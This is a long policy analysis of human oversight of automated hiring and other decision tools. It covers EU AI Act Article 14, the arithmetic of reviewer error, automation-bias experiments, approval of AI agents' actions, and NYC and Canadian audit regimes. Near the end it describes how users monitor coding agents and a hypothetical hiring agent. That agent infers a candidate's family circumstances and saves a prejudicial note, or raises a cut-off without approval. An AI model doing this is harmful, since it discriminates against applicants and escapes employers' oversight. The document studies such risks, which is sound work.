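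In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives. Democracies address this by building distrust into their institutions, which gives citizens better grounds for trusting those institutions. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight from this approach: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency.

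An employer could require reviewers to give reasons for a sample of approvals as well as for overrides, rotate recruiters off review every few months, have two people decide disputed cases, and publish how often reviewers overrule the tool. Courts and elected bodies already watch public agencies, but a company would have to set up most of these checks itself, and it has little reason to do so unless the law requires it.

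### Monitoring instead of approving

Baum and Laux think Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR, because a reviewer who rubber-stamps decisions could satisfy the bare wording of Article 22. To be effective in their sense, an overseer must be systematically prepared by the organisation and in a position to monitor the system and step in to reduce its risks substantially, but she need not take part in most decisions.

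Suppose 600 of the 10,000 applicants have long career gaps. A recruiter who confirms 400 results an hour takes 25 hours to get through all 10,000 and probably saves none of the 600 from rejection. A monitor might notice that the 600 score unusually low, hold their rejections and have someone read their files, which takes 50 hours at five minutes each. That reader could find the applicant with 41 points and the 200 others.

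The example compares good monitoring with bad approval, and Baum and Laux say only that monitoring "may" protect people better. A recruiter who read all 10,000 files carefully could find the same people, but it would take over 800 hours. Monitoring also leaves most of the rejections solely automated under the GDPR, so the employer would need an exception and would have to let applicants reach a person. Monitoring and the 240 hours already estimated for appeals would together take about 290 hours. That still looks like the better option, if monitors do look for patterns.

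In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear account of their responsibilities, some insight into how the AI made its decisions, a meaningful role and contact with other overseers. The workshops had only 12 participants, in four groups of three, so they give little evidence of how common these problems are.

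Baum and Laux see a further difficulty when the same person approves decisions and oversees the system, because she is then checking a process she is part of. *Judges-in-the-loop?* examines this arrangement in courts, which may ask the judges who use a decision-support system to oversee it as well. Long use may also change how the person thinks. After a year of reading scores, a recruiter might treat a career gap as a warning sign even without the tool. Baum and Laux suggest layers of oversight, in which one person watches individual decisions, another looks at overall patterns and a third checks compliance. They also suggest that the system point out where the recruiter's judgments differ from an independent benchmark.

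### How effective is effective enough?

Article 14 sets no test for whether oversight is effective. Sterz and colleagues criticize its list for mixing concrete items, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as proper understanding. The list singles out automation bias among many psychological problems and omits understanding the system's inputs. Yet a recruiter who doesn't know that the form cuts off CVs after two pages will misread the score. Technical standards may fill in some details, but following them creates only a presumption of compliance, and courts will have to decide what "effectively" means.

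Sterz and colleagues defend some vagueness, because a factory robot and a hiring tool need different kinds of oversight. Their definition also doesn't say how much knowledge or power an overseer needs. Baum and Laux add that no ground truth exists for "safe enough".

An employer could set a local threshold even without a universal one. It could mix 100 applications with known scoring errors into the recruiter's ordinary work and require her to catch, say, 80. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but so are the accuracy thresholds that developers set for themselves under Article 9. Having a set figure would also give an inspector something to check. The test would cover only errors that people already know how to recognise, so it would have to accompany monitoring for new ones.

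### Asking too much of people

A person can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it. Experiments can show how often reviewers do, but Article 14 has a drafting problem whatever they find, because it lists what an overseer should be able to do without establishing that people can do it. Crootof and colleagues warned of this when they analysed the Commission's 2021 draft. They thought the law might overload one person by giving her so many powers, and set her up to take the blame.

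Read strictly, the Act requires developers to make high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively, so a developer may not sell a tool as a high-risk system if nobody can oversee it effectively. Human weakness in oversight would then be a reason to keep bad products off the market. But developers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, and few will conclude that their product is impossible to supervise. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives them further discretion.

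Better design can also reduce what the overseer has to do. If the recruiter sees the score only after forming her own view, she doesn't have to resist its influence while she reads. Sterz and colleagues recommend considering this, though they note that forcing people to think first makes them like a system less. It also loses most of the time the system saves, so an employer would probably do it only for a sample or for borderline cases. For hiring, they also mention using a second program to pick out the obviously fair evaluations and leave the rest to a person. That works only if the second program doesn't also classify a low score for a career gap as fair.

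### When each side relies on the other

The developer may assume that employers will train their recruiters, while the employer assumes that a certified tool has oversight built in. The 2021 draft was seriously flawed here because it obliged the deployer to follow the developer's instructions on oversight, but not to train the overseer, give her authority or keep her workload reasonable. Crootof and colleagues concluded that nobody was really responsible for the human and the machine together.

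EU legislators later fixed part of this. Sterz and colleagues point out that the requirement for competent and trained overseers appeared only in the non-binding preamble of the Commission's proposal. The Council and the Parliament moved it into the binding text as Article 26(2). The employer must now use trained overseers even if the manual doesn't mention training.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires anyone to test the recruiter and the tool together. The developer can show that its override button works and the employer can show that its recruiter attended a course, yet the recruiter may still miss nearly every error. American railway guidance suggests a remedy, which is for companies to write down what they assume about human performance so that they can later compare those assumptions with experience. The screening tool's manual could state that its safety case assumes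 recruiters spend five minutes on each file. If the logs then recorded nine seconds per file, the employer would be at fault. If recruiters took five minutes and still missed the errors, the developer would have to explain why it had thought that was enough.

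## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

A recruiter who reviews a screening tool's scores can correct its mistakes, but she can also overrule it when it is right. If she introduces more errors than she corrects, the employer would make fewer mistakes by relying on the tool alone.

### When review reduces errors

Call the tool's error rate *e*, the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects *c*, and the share of its correct results that she wrongly overrides *f*. In *N* cases the tool makes *e* × *N* errors, and she removes *c* × *e* × *N* of them. It gets the other (1 − *e*) × *N* cases right, and she turns *f* × (1 − *e*) × *N* of those into new errors. Since *N* appears on both sides, review reduces errors only if

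*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the tool scores 10,000 applicants and gets 5%, or 500, wrong. The recruiter corrects 40% of these errors, removing 200, but also wrongly overrides 3% of the 9,500 correct results, adding 285. Her review therefore raises the total from 500 errors to 585. She isn't obviously bad at her job, since she leaves 97% of the correct results alone. But correct results outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so even a low rate of wrong overrides adds many errors.

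These invented figures show how the result changes:

| Change from the starting figures | Tool's errors | Removed | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| She corrects 60% of errors | 500 | 300 | 285 | 485 |
| She wrongly overrides 2% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| She wrongly overrides 1% | 500 | 200 | 95 | 395 |
| The tool is wrong in 8% of cases | 800 | 320 | 276 | 756 |
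| The tool is wrong in 1% of cases | 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 |

Rearranging the condition shows that a reviewer helps only when the tool's error rate exceeds *f* / (*c* + *f*). For the original recruiter, that threshold is 3/43, or about 7%. With a tool that is wrong in 1% of cases, she more than triples the errors. To reduce them, she would have to spoil fewer than about one in 250 correct results.

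The formula treats all errors as equally bad. The original recruiter does more good than harm if the errors she removes are at least 1.43 times as harmful as the ones she adds. Someone who cares mainly about wrongful rejections might therefore prefer her 585 errors to the tool's 500, provided most of her new errors are unnecessary interviews.

Employers can easily misread a reviewer's override rate. The original recruiter overrides 485 results, or 4.85%, which is close to the tool's 5% error rate, but 285 of those overrides are wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, rightly argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't really reviewing. But a plausible override rate doesn't show that the operator reviews well, so the employer also has to know which overrides were correct.

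### Better machines leave harder errors

*c* may well fall when the machine improves, though the formula assumes that it stays the same. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (*Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, 2026) showed pairs of photographs to 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Some pairs showed two different people whom one of four commercial systems had wrongly matched. The volunteers didn't know what the software had concluded.

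Reviewers spotted about 91% of the false matches from the lowest of three security settings, but only 79% of those from the highest. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches, and those that remain tend to involve people who look alike. Reviewers' miss rates also varied nearly twofold between systems of similar accuracy, so a buyer who compares only accuracy figures could choose the product whose errors are harder for reviewers to catch.

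The volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches. With *c* at 79% and *f* at 33%, review would reduce errors only if more than about 29% of the matches were false. Reviewers would probably do better on both measures in ordinary use, because the researchers picked difficult pairs for both true and false matches. But real reviewers usually know that the software has declared a match, which may make them less likely to object.

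In Detroit, where the police chief said 96% of matches were false, such reviewers would pass the test easily. Of 100 matches, they would reject about 76 of the 96 false ones and one of the four true ones. But about 20 of the 23 matches they approved would still be false. Review can remove most of a bad tool's errors and still leave matches too unreliable to justify arrests.

Experts don't necessarily do better. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. Overriding every rating they disagreed with would have improved accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time. They caught large errors more often, finding 55% of ratings that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points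 off.

### Doctors with good and bad advice

Many experiments compare people with and without a machine's advice to see whether the advice helps them. The formula concerns whether the person improves the machine's results. One crossover study allowed both comparisons. Forty clinicians checked the same 200 scans for a torn knee ligament twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it.

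The clinicians also corrected most of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the 8,000 assisted readings, and the clinician still gave the right answer in 67% of those. Clinicians rejected only about one in 150 correct diagnoses. Review therefore cut the error rate from about 9% to under 4%, a far better result than the hypothetical recruiter's.

Automation bias still caused many of the remaining mistakes. In 132 of the 290 incorrect readings in the assisted round (45.5%), a clinician who had been right without the AI accepted its wrong diagnosis. The researchers had warned everyone that diagnoses marked as low-confidence were unreliable, yet the clinicians did worse on some of these than they had done alone. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them, which suggests that reviewers are probably poor judges of how well they resist the machine's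 influence.

Reviewers did much worse in a mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

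The design probably exaggerates the problem, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. But a recruiter who has seen the tool give sensible scores for months is in a similar position when it starts penalising carers. Experience reduced the radiologists' errors but didn't eliminate them.

The evidence on language models is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly alone. It also cites 2026 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies and found that doctors with a language model did better on average than doctors without one. The size of the benefit varied widely, and the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias.

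### Recruiters and lenders with biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the most relevant experiment for hiring, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Another 528 people, playing the applicants, added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for job performance and decided how much of a loan to repay.

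The researchers trained two kinds of AI on the results. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" kind used neither. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from one kind of AI or no advice. They earned more if an applicant they chose performed well or repaid more.

The professionals followed the discriminatory generic AI as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Their choices favoured women when they had no advice, but favoured men when they had the generic AI's advice. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the bias over nationality.

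But even when the AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and as a group they earned no more with AI than without. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. Neither label fits perfectly, since the professionals often rejected the advice but still followed enough of it to discriminate.

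In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), therefore calls for more than human checks. The experiment was artificial, however, because the professionals knew nothing about the applicants that the AI didn't, and they couldn't read a cover letter or phone anyone.

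HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which American participants behaved similarly. They picked three of five candidates for interview, first without advice and then with suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Their choices reflected the bias in the advice. The four qualified candidates in each group had equal credentials, so differences in merit could not justify the pattern.

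### What earlier research found

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. This is roughly what we would expect from the formula, since people who are worse than the machine will usually make more correct results wrong than wrong results correct.

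In experiments from 2019, Green and Chen asked people online to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score still made worse predictions than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. The scores also pushed their risk estimates up for Black defendants and down for white ones. Green's case against relying on human reviewers draws on research like this, though the participants were laypeople rather than judges.

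*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cites a 2018 study of hiring at 15 service-sector firms that used a job test. Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations made worse hires on average. They may have had harder vacancies to fill, so the association doesn't prove that their overrides were mistakes. But if managers generally had good private reasons to overrule the test, we would expect those who did so more often to make better hires.

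### Reviewers who caught the errors

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether the county should investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Software gives them a risk score based on county records. De-Arteaga and colleagues discovered that a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong scores. In their 2020 study, workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

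These workers knew what the caller had alleged, which the score didn't take into account. They could also look through the family's records and see when a low score conflicted with an alarming file. Their job was to gather facts and form a view on each report, so they had more time than a recruiter confirming 400 results an hour. They had the authority to depart from the score, though a supervisor sometimes had to agree.

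The study can't show which of these advantages mattered most. It also measured whether workers departed from wrong scores, not whether they made the right decision about the child. Still, the result would be hard to explain if people always deferred to machines.

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, software suggests 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters can use the list, ignore it or search more than 180,000 CVs themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies and calculated women's chances of selection divided by men's, where 1 means equal chances. The ratio was 0.70 for the software's top suggestions, 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the suggestions and 0.85 for those who looked at them before searching.

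The recruiters raised the ratio to 0.79 by choosing among the software's suggestions, and it reached 0.88 after their own searches. A reviewer who can only accept or reject names on a list can't search for others. In the hiring example, she might pick the fairest 500 from the tool's top 1,000, but she would never see the applicant with 41 points.

These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Recruiters decided when to use the suggestions, so the two groups of vacancies may have differed. Kaya also works for Jobindex. The ratio doesn't show whether the recruiters contacted the right people, and the company doesn't know who got the jobs. But the contrast with the Joint Research Centre's experiment is suggestive, because the Danish recruiters could look for evidence that the software hadn't given them.

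An average catch rate can also obscure a type of error that the reviewer almost always misses. If the recruiter, like the tool, marks applicants down for career gaps, she may catch 40% of its errors overall but almost none of those that affect carers. She needs information that could change her mind, such as the applicant's explanation of the gap, as well as the freedom to disagree with the score.

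### Remedies for automation bias

Researchers have recommended many more remedies than they have tested. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which maps existing reviews of the subject, notes that those reviews mostly present remedies as design principles rather than evaluating their effects. Individual experiments have had mixed results.

If a recruiter records her own view before she sees an AI's score, the score can't influence that initial view. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI. But she can still change her mind for the worse after seeing the score. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and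 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make the wrong switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did little to protect clinicians from the AI's errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by over 11 percentage points, and by about nine points when the predictions came with explanations.

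*Trusting the Tool* plausibly suggests that, for human review to succeed, checking the AI's answer must be easy compared with doing the task alone. The tool described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) seems to meet this condition. In debt cases, a court may rule for the creditor because the debtor never responded, but somebody has to check that the creditor's papers are in order. An assistant that cited the relevant passages cut people's errors by between 47% and 62% on three of the requirements and reduced review time by 24% to 34%. In hiring, a recruiter can check a quoted line from a CV in seconds but can't check a statement that "career continuity" contributed minus 12 points to a candidate's score.

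The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on data labelled by AI. They were less likely to fix wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work.

**Training.** The knee study shows that a warning isn't enough. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations, but most of the bias remained. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, links decision quality to how intensively people verify the AI's output, and concludes that both organisational and technical design matter. That suggests teaching recruiters how to check a score rather than just telling them to be careful.

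Training may also wear off. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Spatola (2026) reports that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. A test at the end of training would miss this decline. Spatola wants agencies to test reviewers after repeated exposure to a system.

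**Seeded test cases.** *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular tests with planted errors, partly to keep reviewers in the habit of checking. Such tests also need correct cases, which are harder to use well. A recruiter who wrongly overrides 3% of correct results might override anywhere from none to six in a test of 100 correct cases. The employer would need well over 1,000 such cases to distinguish her 3% rate from the 2.1% at which she would break even.

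Suppose an override takes effect only if two recruiters independently agree on it. If each catches 40% of the errors, both will catch only 16%, or 80 of the 500. But they will both wrongly override only 0.09% of the correct results, or about nine. That leaves the employer with 429 errors, compared with 585 with one recruiter. The second recruiter needs to read only the 485 files that the first wants to change, which takes about 40 hours at five minutes each.

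If either recruiter could override the tool alone, there would be many more errors, about 741. Both calculations assume the recruiters' mistakes are independent.

**Withholding the machine's advice.** The knee researchers identified 16 scans, 8% of the total, on which the AI was more likely to mislead than to help. In a simulation based on existing readings, they estimated that hiding its advice on those scans would cut cases of automation bias by 41.7% and lose only 3.2% of its useful corrections. Total mistakes would fall by just 8.6%. Another simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, found that hiding weak predictions helps when the person is better than the machine, but not when the machine is better.

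### The hours that review takes

Suppose the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and the recruiter spends 833 hours reading all 10,000 applications. If she catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides only 1% of the correct results, she removes a net 105 errors, at about eight hours per error. If the tool is wrong in only 1% of cases, and she still catches 40% of the errors but wrongly overrides only 0.2% of the correct results, each error removed takes about 41 hours. As tools improve, even excellent review takes more time for each error it removes.

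Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which a reviewer can look up nine lines in a draft at three minutes each, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The applicant with 41 points loses an interview and possibly a job because of the error, but the employer doesn't bear most of that loss, so an employer that counts only its own hours will review less than it should.

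Full review becomes impossible at larger volumes. A platform that makes a million decisions a day would need more than 10,000 reviewers on eight-hour shifts to spend five minutes on each decision. About 350 reviewers could spend ten seconds on each, but that is too little time to read a file.

The employer can get better results in fewer hours by limiting review to the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose 1,000 applications lie close to the cut-off and contain 300 of the 500 errors. Their error rate is 30%, far above the 7% at which the original recruiter becomes useful. If she reviews only those, which takes 83 hours, she removes 120 errors and adds 21. The total falls to 401, whereas it rose when she reviewed the whole pile.

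But a score of 41 may be far from the cut-off. A review of borderline cases would then miss this applicant, even though the tool is wrong about her. The employer would also need to review a random sample of the other files and give rejected applicants a way to object.

### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as searching for information, sending messages and changing records. Most rules on human review assume a simpler arrangement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) points out that existing models of oversight suit a classifier whose output goes to a person. It distinguishes a model's output, the decision an agent bases on it, and the resulting action. A person can step in between the screening tool's score and the rejection email, but an agent may go through all three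 stages before anyone looks.

Suppose the employer replaces its tool with a hiring agent that takes 30 actions per applicant, such as opening the CV, looking up former employers, emailing referees, updating a database and booking interviews. For 10,000 applicants, that is 300,000 actions. A recruiter who approves each one in ten seconds again spends 833 hours, but without reading any application properly.

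A reviewer who approves each action will also struggle to reduce errors. If the agent gets one action in 500 wrong and she catches at most 40% of these errors, she must refuse fewer than about one correct action in 1,250 to prevent more errors than she causes. If an application takes 30 actions, however, nearly 6% of applications will contain a mistake. Reviewing finished applications with the same catch rate, she could wrongly reject up to about one correct application in 40 before doing more harm than good. The comparison is a little unfair to step-by-step approval, because wrongly refusing an action may cause only a short delay, but it still suggests that people should review results they can understand rather than isolated steps.

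Actions that look harmless individually can also do harm in sequence. The agent might search for the applicant's name, open a public post about her parent's illness, and save a note that she "may have limited availability". A recruiter could reasonably approve the search and the page visit, and the note would then look to the recruiter like a routine database entry.

Much of the evidence on how people approve agents' actions comes from programming, where agents spread early. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users approved them without reading. But someone who approves 13 requests out of 14 is in much the same position as the radiologists who had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

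Many users stop approving individual actions. In another analysis that year, Anthropic found that newcomers let the agent act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with long experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed, which may have made their supervision more effective. But programmers can usually undo a bad change, while an employer can't unsend a rejection or an email that tells an applicant's current boss she is looking for another job.

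Several proposals would reserve approval for the steps that matter. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that when an agent's schedule leaves a competent reviewer too little time to judge an action, the organisation should set limits in advance and let the agent act within them, instead of putting the action in an approval queue. Darapaneni and colleagues want controls to apply when an agent tries to use a tool, so that permission to read a CV doesn't include permission to email a referee. Anthropic said in 2025 that restricting the files and websites its coding agent could reach had cut permission requests by 84% in its own use.

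The employer might let the hiring agent read applications and draft messages without approval. The agent would need a person's approval to reject someone, contact a third party or make an offer, and it could never search for information about applicants' health or family circumstances. The recruiter would then handle perhaps one or two approvals per applicant instead of 30, each about something she understands.

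The reviewer's options at that point also matter. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* uses the term "trivial monitoring" for cases where a person can influence the result only by accepting or stopping a process. It attributes more potential to arrangements where people and software exchange information repeatedly, although these make outcomes harder to predict and explain. A recruiter who can tell the agent to ask the applicant about her career gap has more influence than one who can only click "allow" or "deny".

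Employers could also have a second AI check the routine actions and send the suspicious ones to a person. *Counting the Bandages* tested an AI reviewer on short documents with planted errors. It caught 32% of them with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine, so a machine's catch rate also depends on how much checking the employer pays for. When the reviewer could choose how much to check, it almost always checked everything or nothing, depending on the error rate the researchers had stated. *Trusting the Tool* looks at language models that audit code, which may defer to another program's findings much as people do. An AI reviewer doesn't tire of routine checks as a recruiter does, but it could share the blind spots of the agent it checks, especially if the same model runs both.

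The hardest part is deciding in advance which steps are consequential. Sending a rejection obviously is. Raising the cut-off from 60 to 65 changes only one setting, so an employer might let the agent do it without asking, but it could reject several hundred people at once. A list of actions that need approval should therefore take account of how many people each action affects and whether anyone can reverse it.

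## Do duties on developers and deployers prevent harm?

A reviewer helps only if she corrects more errors than she adds. A similar condition applies to lifecycle duties, but organisations also have to carry them out before they can find anything. If a law leads to real tests of half the unfair tools in use, the tests expose half of those, and someone repairs half of the exposed tools, the law fixes one unfair tool in eight. If only 5% of unfair tools are tested, the law can fix at most 5%, even with perfect tests and repairs. A disappointing result may therefore mean that organisations ignored the duty, the tests were poor, or nobody acted on the findings.

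### Who follows New York's audit law

The best-studied duty for hiring tools comes from New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city has enforced since July 2023. It covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to select people for jobs or promotions. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an independent auditor must test the tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 a day.

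The audit compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

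For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a motivated applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Our employer could say that the score counts for 30% of its decision and that experience and qualifications count for 35% each. It would then not need an audit, but a competitor that gave the same tool's score the most weight, at 40%, would. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

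Outsiders can't check such claims. A missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, that it has no such tool, or that it has decided its tool is exempt. The researchers call this "null compliance", so their figure of 5% can't be read as a compliance rate. Employers can similarly decide that laws on solely automated decisions don't apply to their tools.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, since a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue under federal discrimination law. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for not publishing results at $547,500 a year, which may be less than a lawsuit would cost. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

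The city did little to uncover violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. His staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. That department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

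Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and gains from stricter enforcement. The city accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the city no power to look for such violations, but the comptroller's office says it does. Relying on complaints suits this law badly, because applicants who never receive a notice have no reason to complain.

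### What the published audits found

This evidence shows that many employers escaped the duty and that the city hardly enforced it, but not whether audits work when employers do commission them. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, low enough to deserve a closer look.

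However, many of the audits used poor data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. For audits that disclosed the number of such applicants, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could really be below 0.8 if all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, and 28% if they had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else. About one audit in six used test data instead of records of real applicants, and some auditors had filled in the scores with a random-number generator, which complies with a duty to produce a document but provides no information about the tool.

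There is little evidence that employers fixed any faults. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. The reports rarely identified the version of the tool, so even where a ratio rose, nobody could tell whether the developer had fixed a fault or different people had applied.

The law's measure can also miss bias in the decision that matters. For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can't reliably detect bias, because two groups may have similar scores around the median but differ elsewhere. In the hiring example, 490 of the 1,000 minority applicants could score above the median while only 20 are among the 500 whom the employer interviews.

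| | Minority | Everyone else | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 9,000 | |
| Above the median | 490 (49%) | 4,510 (50.1%) | 0.98 |
| Interviewed | 20 (2%) | 480 (5.3%) | 0.38 |

The employer would publish the 0.98. Filippi and colleagues work at Holistic AI, an auditing company, but their objection to the formula holds regardless of where they work.

Averages across employers can hide bias too, and the city's rules let auditors pool data from several customers of the same developer. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained about four million applications to 156 employers. The applicants had all played online games that the company pymetrics used to score them. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact. But when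 the researchers examined each position separately, 82 of the 772 with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 that chance was unlikely to explain. Those 82 positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

The data come from 2018 to 2022, before New York began enforcing its law, so they don't show what the law achieved. But these disparities remained even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before release. Its own pooled check missed them, while a test of each position found them. This suggests that legislators should specify better audits rather than give up on them.

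Neither kind of audit would have helped the applicant with 41 points. The law doesn't cover carers as a group, so an audit could detect her case only as a difference between the sexes. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the career-gap penalty moved her and the 200 others, all women, from the top half of the scores to the bottom half. Women's ratio would still be about 0.85, and the tool would pass.

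### Canada's impact assessments

Canada has required federal agencies to assess automated decision systems since 2019. An agency's answers to a questionnaire place its system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels require stricter safeguards. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, agencies must review their published assessments on a schedule and after any change in what the system does or where they use it. An agency can't lower its system's level by promising safeguards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that since 2023, agencies have also had to publish the assessment and peer review findings before launch.

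The questionnaire may not reveal much, even though the procedure is demanding on paper. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. The assessment had a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes were very high, and little about why the tool might go wrong. The questions on training data covered only its general type, so a developer that had trained the screening tool on people without career gaps could truthfully answer "employment records".

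In the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, a Canadian official named Deshaies says that the assessments improved over the scheme's first five years but still vary in quality. He suggests that agencies produce more robust assessments when they consult his team, which they don't have to do. He is judging his own programme, but his admission that quality varies makes him more believable.

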